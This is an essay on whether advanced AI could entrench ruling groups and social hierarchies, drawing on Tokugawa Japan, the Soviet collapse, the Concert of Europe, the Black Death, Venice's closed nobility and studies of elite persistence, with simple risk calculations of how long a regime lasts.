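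Several things besides faster research could strengthen the leader. Popular products bring in money for chips, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could use customer feedback to train better models. Secrecy would also help, especially if AI did research that used to require thousands of people who might talk or change jobs.

A country that trails the leader in AI can use published research, stolen technology, smuggled chips and models that anyone can download. It can also save money by avoiding experiments that the leader has already shown to fail. A country doesn't need the best model to do harm. In tests that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight Chinese model learned to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

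Most countries neither lead in AI nor follow closely. Downloadable models let them use AI that is only months old, but they still need chips and electricity to run it. If those became the main source of wealth, the United States and China could keep trading places at the top while poorer countries could no longer rise as China did.

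## What ended stable orders in the past

Few of the governments that ruled in 1800 survived the next two centuries. Anyone who expects AI to freeze a hierarchy has to explain why the things that ended earlier ones would not end this one. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four of them: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. Economic shocks, such as a plague or a collapse in export prices, also belong on the list.

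### Japan and the American fleet

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan as shoguns, or military rulers, for more than 250 years. Some 260 lords governed their own domains, but each had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave his wife and heir there as hostages when he went home. Most people inherited their rank, with the samurai, the warrior class, at the top. The government allowed very little foreign trade. It had almost completely suppressed the use of guns, according to a history that *AGI and Lock-in* cites. Suppressing guns was safe only as long as no well-armed outsider appeared.

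In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogun's chief councillor knew that Japan could not beat them. He asked the lords for advice, which broke with precedent and drew them into national politics. The shogunate signed treaties with the Americans in 1854 and 1858, the second without the emperor's consent. Its opponents could now say that a military government had failed to defend the country, and they rallied around the emperor, who had long been powerless.

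In 1862 the shogunate relaxed the hostage system, partly so the lords could spend more on defence. Satsuma and Choshu, two strong domains in the south-west, bought Western rifles and ships and formed an alliance in 1866. That summer the shogun's forces failed to subdue Choshu. In January 1868 the allies seized the imperial palace, proclaimed the emperor's rule and defeated the last shogun's larger army. Within ten years the new government had abolished the domains and the samurai's hereditary pay.

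Domestic rivals, not a foreign army, overthrew the shogunate. Perry's ships made it look weak and gave its rivals a reason to arm, so the risk of rebellion, low for two centuries, rose sharply within a few years. A government that has made itself safe from its own people may become vulnerable to them again when an outside threat appears.

### Old men in the Kremlin

The Soviet Union's leaders had little to fear from invasion or, for decades, from revolt, but they still grew old. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The ruling committee then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54 and believed the system needed reform to survive. He relaxed censorship, and in 1989 he let voters choose between candidates for a new parliament. The price of oil, the main export, had roughly halved in 1986, and shortages in the shops grew worse.

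In 1990 the fifteen Soviet republics held their own elections, which gave their leaders authority that did not come from the Communist Party. Boris Yeltsin won the presidency of the Russian republic in June 1991. On 18 August a group of hardliners detained Gorbachev at his holiday home, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces of the KGB, the security service, declined to storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out among a large crowd, and the coup collapsed within three days. More than 90% of voters in Ukraine chose independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

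In 1991 the Soviet state had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, but Gorbachev could hardly threaten to use them on Kyiv or on Yeltsin's offices near the Kremlin. He still had conventional forces, and Soviet troops had killed civilians in Vilnius as recently as that January. But the Soviet leaders disagreed about using force, and some of the men they relied on refused to use it.

*AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. China's market reforms, for example, began only after Mao Zedong died in 1976. Caplan also thinks that party members lost faith because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. But the paper also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both claims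 can be true, because most dictators lose power before old age matters, but in a one-party state that has brought coups and mass protests under control, the leader's death may be the main opportunity for change.

Some leaders stayed in power after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Communist Party leaders of Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan became presidents of the new states and ruled for another quarter of a century.

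### An agreement between rulers

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to settle European disputes together, and France soon joined them. The Concert of Europe, as this arrangement was called, came closer than anything else in that century to freezing both borders and hierarchies. Austrian troops suppressed a revolution in Naples in 1821, French troops restored the king of Spain's full powers in 1823, and Russian troops helped the Austrian emperor defeat a Hungarian revolt in 1849. The five powers did not fight each other for almost forty years.

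But governments had to satisfy a changing public. Newspapers reached more readers, and nationalists wanted borders that followed peoples instead of dynasties. After the revolutions of 1848, French voters elected Napoleon's nephew, who soon made himself emperor and wanted to undo the settlement of 1815. When Russia destroyed an Ottoman fleet in November 1853, the British press called it a massacre and pushed a divided cabinet towards war. The next spring, Britain and France joined the Ottomans against Russia in the Crimean War. Russia had saved Austria's emperor five years earlier, but Austria threatened to join the war against Russia.

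Russia lost the Crimean War and no longer wanted to protect Austria. Austria then lost most of Lombardy in 1859 and its leading position in Germany in 1866, when Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles that fired several times as fast as Austrian ones. By 1871 Italy and Germany were unified states, and the ruling families of Naples, Tuscany and Hanover had lost their thrones.

Historians disagree about how much of this was inevitable because of nationalism. Paul Schroeder, for example, put much of the blame on British diplomacy during the Crimean crisis. Either way, the order lasted only while each great power wanted it. Once Russia stopped defending Austria, the smaller rulers who relied on Austria became vulnerable too.

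### The Black Death and wages

The plague of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the people in England but left the fields and ploughs intact. Landlords who once had workers to spare now competed for them. In 1351 Parliament banned paying or accepting more than the usual pre-plague wages, but many employers broke the law because their crops would otherwise have gone unharvested. By the mid-fifteenth century, a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as it had before the plague. Serfdom, which bound peasants to a lord's estate, had mostly disappeared from England by 1500.

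In a simple model, wages are proportional to land per worker raised to the power of 0.4. If plague kills 40% of the workers, land per worker immediately rises by two-thirds and wages rise by 23%. The rest of the wage increase in England came later, as the plague returned and the population stayed low.

Labour scarcity did not help workers everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound peasants more tightly to their estates, because peasants there had fewer towns to flee to and royal courts protected them less. Labourers gained where they could leave for a better offer, so scarcity raised wages only where employers failed to act together.

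### Scheidel's four levellers

The Black Death is one of the main cases in Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017). Laine cites the book's argument that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have greatly reduced inequality. Scheidel's most striking example of war is Japan, where the richest 1% received about 20% of all income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had destroyed much of what they earned from property. But Scheidel says most wars before the twentieth century moved wealth from one elite to another, and only wars that mobilised whole populations reduced income inequality on a large scale.

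Critics point to peacetime declines in inequality. Income inequality fell in most of Latin America in the 2000s, though Scheidel considers the fall too small and too brief to count as an exception. Top incomes also fell in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, but Scheidel replies that the threat of war changed Swedish politics. The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes the explanation more generally, arguing that wealth became more equal in the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, which they continued to do long after 1945.

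Plague also reduces inequality less reliably than the English case suggests. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the 1630 epidemic in northern Italy did not reduce inequality the way the Black Death had, although it was about as deadly in some cities. By then, rich families had adopted inheritance rules that kept their estates undivided.

If Scheidel is right, a government that used AI to prevent wars and revolutions would also prevent the events that have narrowed the largest gaps between rich and poor. Waldenström argues that saving and ordinary politics can narrow them too, but most people saved out of wages, which AI could reduce. Neither theory explains whether the same families stay at the top. A country can become more equal while its old elite stays slightly ahead of everyone else.

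### How Venice closed its ruling class

In the thirteenth century, new families could still enter the Great Council of Venice, the assembly that chose the city's officials. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, attribute this openness to trade, and especially to a contract called the colleganza. An investor funded a voyage, a merchant who might own nothing made it, and they shared the profit. Successful merchants then won seats from older families. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s.

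Venice's older families failed four times between 1286 and 1296 to pass rules that would protect them, then succeeded on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat in the Great Council in the previous four years could return with 12 of 40 votes in a smaller council that the old families controlled, while most outsiders faced far greater obstacles. By 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could take a seat.

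Those excluded resisted. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the council chamber with eleven associates while armed supporters waited in the square outside. Someone had overheard the plan, and the twelve were executed that night. An armed revolt in 1310 failed because a defector had revealed it and a storm kept two groups of rebels from coordinating. Some historians see that revolt as a personal or family feud, but Puga and Trefler treat it as a likely reaction to the closure.

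The nobles used both repression and favours. Within weeks of the revolt they set up the Council of Ten, a secret security body that had its own police force by 1319. They had also been giving Great Council seats to families that might otherwise have led the opposition. The Great Council grew from about 415 members to about 950, and 107 of the 257 families in it in 1323 had held no seats just before the closure.

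Next they closed the most profitable trade to commoners. Only nobles could bid for the state's galleys, which carried silk and spices, and a law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their taxable wealth. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving colleganza contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

Puga and Trefler calculate that families left the Great Council at a rate of 1.2% a year before the closure and 0.14% a year between 1323 and 1500. At constant rates, a family could expect to keep its place for about 83 years under the old rules and about 700 under the new ones. Fewer deaths cannot explain the change, because the Black Death reached Venice in 1348. The plague weakened landlords in England, but the Venetian nobility kept its monopoly.

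Many nobles became poor and used their votes to reserve government jobs for themselves. Meanwhile, twelve families held half of the shares in the galley trade between 1495 and 1529. They had secured their position partly by intermarrying, and none of the families admitted during the closure became important in the marriage network. The rules and the leading families had become nearly fixed, while the gap between rich and poor nobles widened.

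The regime lasted until 1797. The nobles had controlled the city for five centuries, but Venice had long since lost its central place in European trade and was too weak to keep foreign armies off its land. French troops under Napoleon occupied its mainland cities and encouraged revolts there. On 12 May the Great Council voted 512 to 30 to hand over power, without the quorum its rules required.

### Families that outlast regimes

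A family's advantages can outlast the social order that created them. China is the most severe test of this. In the 1950s the Communists took landlords' land and nationalised businesses, and during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 they persecuted people from the old upper classes and shut many of their children out of education. *Persistence Through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that these campaigns removed most of the elite's advantage for a generation, but that the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling. It also found signs that families had passed on skills and attitudes to work, and that ties between relatives had survived.

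In Florence, Barone and Mocetti found traces of how families ranked in 1427 almost six centuries later. People whose surname belonged to a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 earn about 5% more today than people with a surname from the 10th percentile, and they have about 12% more wealth in property. Descendants of lawyers, bankers and goldsmiths are slightly more likely to have the same occupation. Surnames are imperfect evidence of descent, and many families died out or moved away. If those families had kept no advantage, the earnings elasticity would fall from 0.04 to about 0.016.

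These effects are small, but much larger than one would expect from how quickly incomes usually converge. If each generation inherits a share b of the previous generation's gap between two families, a share bⁿ of the original gap remains after n generations.

| Persistence rate b | Left after 3 generations | Left after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 6% |
| 0.79 | 49% | 9% |
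| 0.99 | 97% | 90% |

Studies of countries such as Italy and the United States often find that somewhat more than 40% of an income gap between families passes from parents to children. Barone and Mocetti estimate 46% for Florence today. At that rate, less than a millionth of a gap would survive the roughly twenty generations since 1427. For 4% to survive, an average of about 85% would have to pass to each new generation. Barone and Mocetti find that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century, and that grandparents may also affect children in ways that a comparison with parents misses.

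The economist Gregory Clark thinks that high persistence of social status across generations is normal everywhere. His 2014 book followed rare surnames in countries as different as Sweden, India and Chile. He proposed a nearly universal persistence rate of 0.75, according to *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness. An Interdisciplinary Research Review on Social Inequality*. For instance, surnames that arrived in England with the Norman conquest were still slightly overrepresented at Oxford and Cambridge in the late twentieth century. *The inheritance of social status* (Clark, 2023) used family trees covering 422,374 people in England and put the rate at 0.79, unchanged since 1600 despite mass schooling and the welfare state. For wealth, Clark found a rate of 0.84 to 0.86.

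*Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, which Clark co-wrote, found similar rates in Hungary between 1949 and 2017. For one group of high-status surnames, persistence was 0.80 among inventors and 0.71 among people listed in *Who Is Who* books, over a period that covers communism and what followed.

Other researchers doubt that such numbers measure ordinary mobility. Torche and Corvalan (2022) argue in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* that the persistence of a surname's average status cannot be compared with the persistence of individual status. Averaging largely cancels out individual luck but keeps whatever the whole group shares. If a rare name belongs mostly to an ethnic minority, the figure may show how slowly that minority is catching up. Santavirta and Stuhler found in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* that the meaning of name-based estimates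 also depends on how researchers sampled the data.

The English family trees avoid some of these problems but have others. Clark observed that relatives' similarity in status declines with genetic distance much as genetic inheritance would predict, and suggested that genes might explain why status persists. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (Benning, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed his data and found that relatives with similar jobs also had fathers with similar wealth, so the data cannot separate the effects of genes from those of wealth. Clark had also counted the same people many times, with 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins in one group coming from only 1,878 individuals. After correcting for this, the reanalysis found that the resemblance between parents and children had generally declined over time, which contradicts his claim that mobility never changed.

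Even if Clark is right, a family loses about half of its advantage every three generations. A frozen ranking would need a persistence rate close to 1. In the Chinese study, families that lost their property recovered partly through skills and education. AI could close that route if machines did all valuable work. Families that kept their property would then no longer face competition from the skilled children of people who had none.

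### How separate risks add up

How long an order lasts depends on the combined risk of everything that could end it. Suppose a ruling group faces a 3% chance each year of losing power in a coup, 2% in a succession, 1% in a revolt and 0.5% in a foreign defeat. The total is about 6.5% a year, so the group can expect to last about 15 years (1 ÷ 0.065).

| What changes | Total yearly risk | Expected life |
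|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | 15 years |
| Succession risk disappears | 4.5% | 22 years |
| Coup risk falls to 0.1% | 3.6% | 28 years |
| Coup and revolt risks fall to 0.1% each | 2.7% | 37 years |
| Coup, revolt and succession risks fall to 0.1% each | 0.8% | 125 years |
| All four risks fall to 0.1% each | 0.4% | 250 years |

The percentages are invented, though coups are also the largest danger in Svolik's data on dictators. Foreign defeat causes one in thirteen of the group's expected falls at first, and five in eight after the other three risks drop to 0.1%. How long the rulers last comes to depend on whichever danger they fail to control, as it did in Venice.

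The sum assumes that the risks are independent, but one danger can increase another. In Japan, an American fleet made a rebellion more likely, and in the Soviet Union, a change of leader made elections and then secession possible. If a foreign threat raised the risk of a coup back to 3%, the ruling group's expected time in power would fall from 125 years to 27, even without an invasion. A ruling group may therefore look safest just before a shock that exposes it to several dangers at once.

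### Which causes AI would remove

AI could remove the ageing and death of rulers more fully than the other causes of collapse, through better medicine or the transfer of power to software. This would do little for a ruler whose generals were still plotting, but a great deal for one who no longer feared generals or crowds. In the example, reducing the succession risk as well extends the group's expected life from 37 years to 125. A Soviet Union with an ageless Brezhnev might have kept its censorship and one-party elections much longer, though it would still have faced falling oil prices.

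Whether AI ends rebellion depends on who controls the machines. In August 1991, the KGB's men declined an order to storm the Russian parliament. Loyal automated forces would have carried it out, but they would not have settled who was entitled to give it, since Gorbachev, the coup plotters and Yeltsin all claimed authority that week. If the machines had obeyed whoever held the right codes, the struggle might have been shorter but its outcome no more predictable.

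Foreign intervention would remain possible as long as there was more than one great power. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a world government would remove that possibility, and that the absence of one so far is weak evidence about the future because the technology to run one is recent. An AI-enforced treaty might also succeed where the Concert of Europe failed, since under such a treaty Austria could not have abandoned Russia after promising its support. Without a world government or a treaty of this kind, rivals in an AI race would have the means and a motive to weaken each other's governments. They could also do so by example, as the West did when Soviet party members compared its living standards with their own.

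Advanced AI would probably stop economic shocks from helping workers. In the wage model used for the Black Death, machines that did as much work as the whole labour force would halve the land per worker, counting machines as workers, and lower wages by 24%. If employers could buy more machines, a plague would no longer make labour scarce. Shocks could still move wealth from one group of owners to another, much as new trade routes hurt the merchants of Venice.

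AI would at first make technological and social change more dangerous to those in power. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, and AI could change how people communicate and what they believe far more quickly. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this danger would end once people had invented every major technology, or earlier if one coalition became so strong that no invention could help its rivals enough to threaten it. Until then, AI's faster thinking could bring many inventions, crises and shifts of power in a single year. If all the dangers in the example came ten times as fast, the ruling group that had cut its yearly risk to 0.8% could expect to last about twelve years, less than it could have expected before it had AI.
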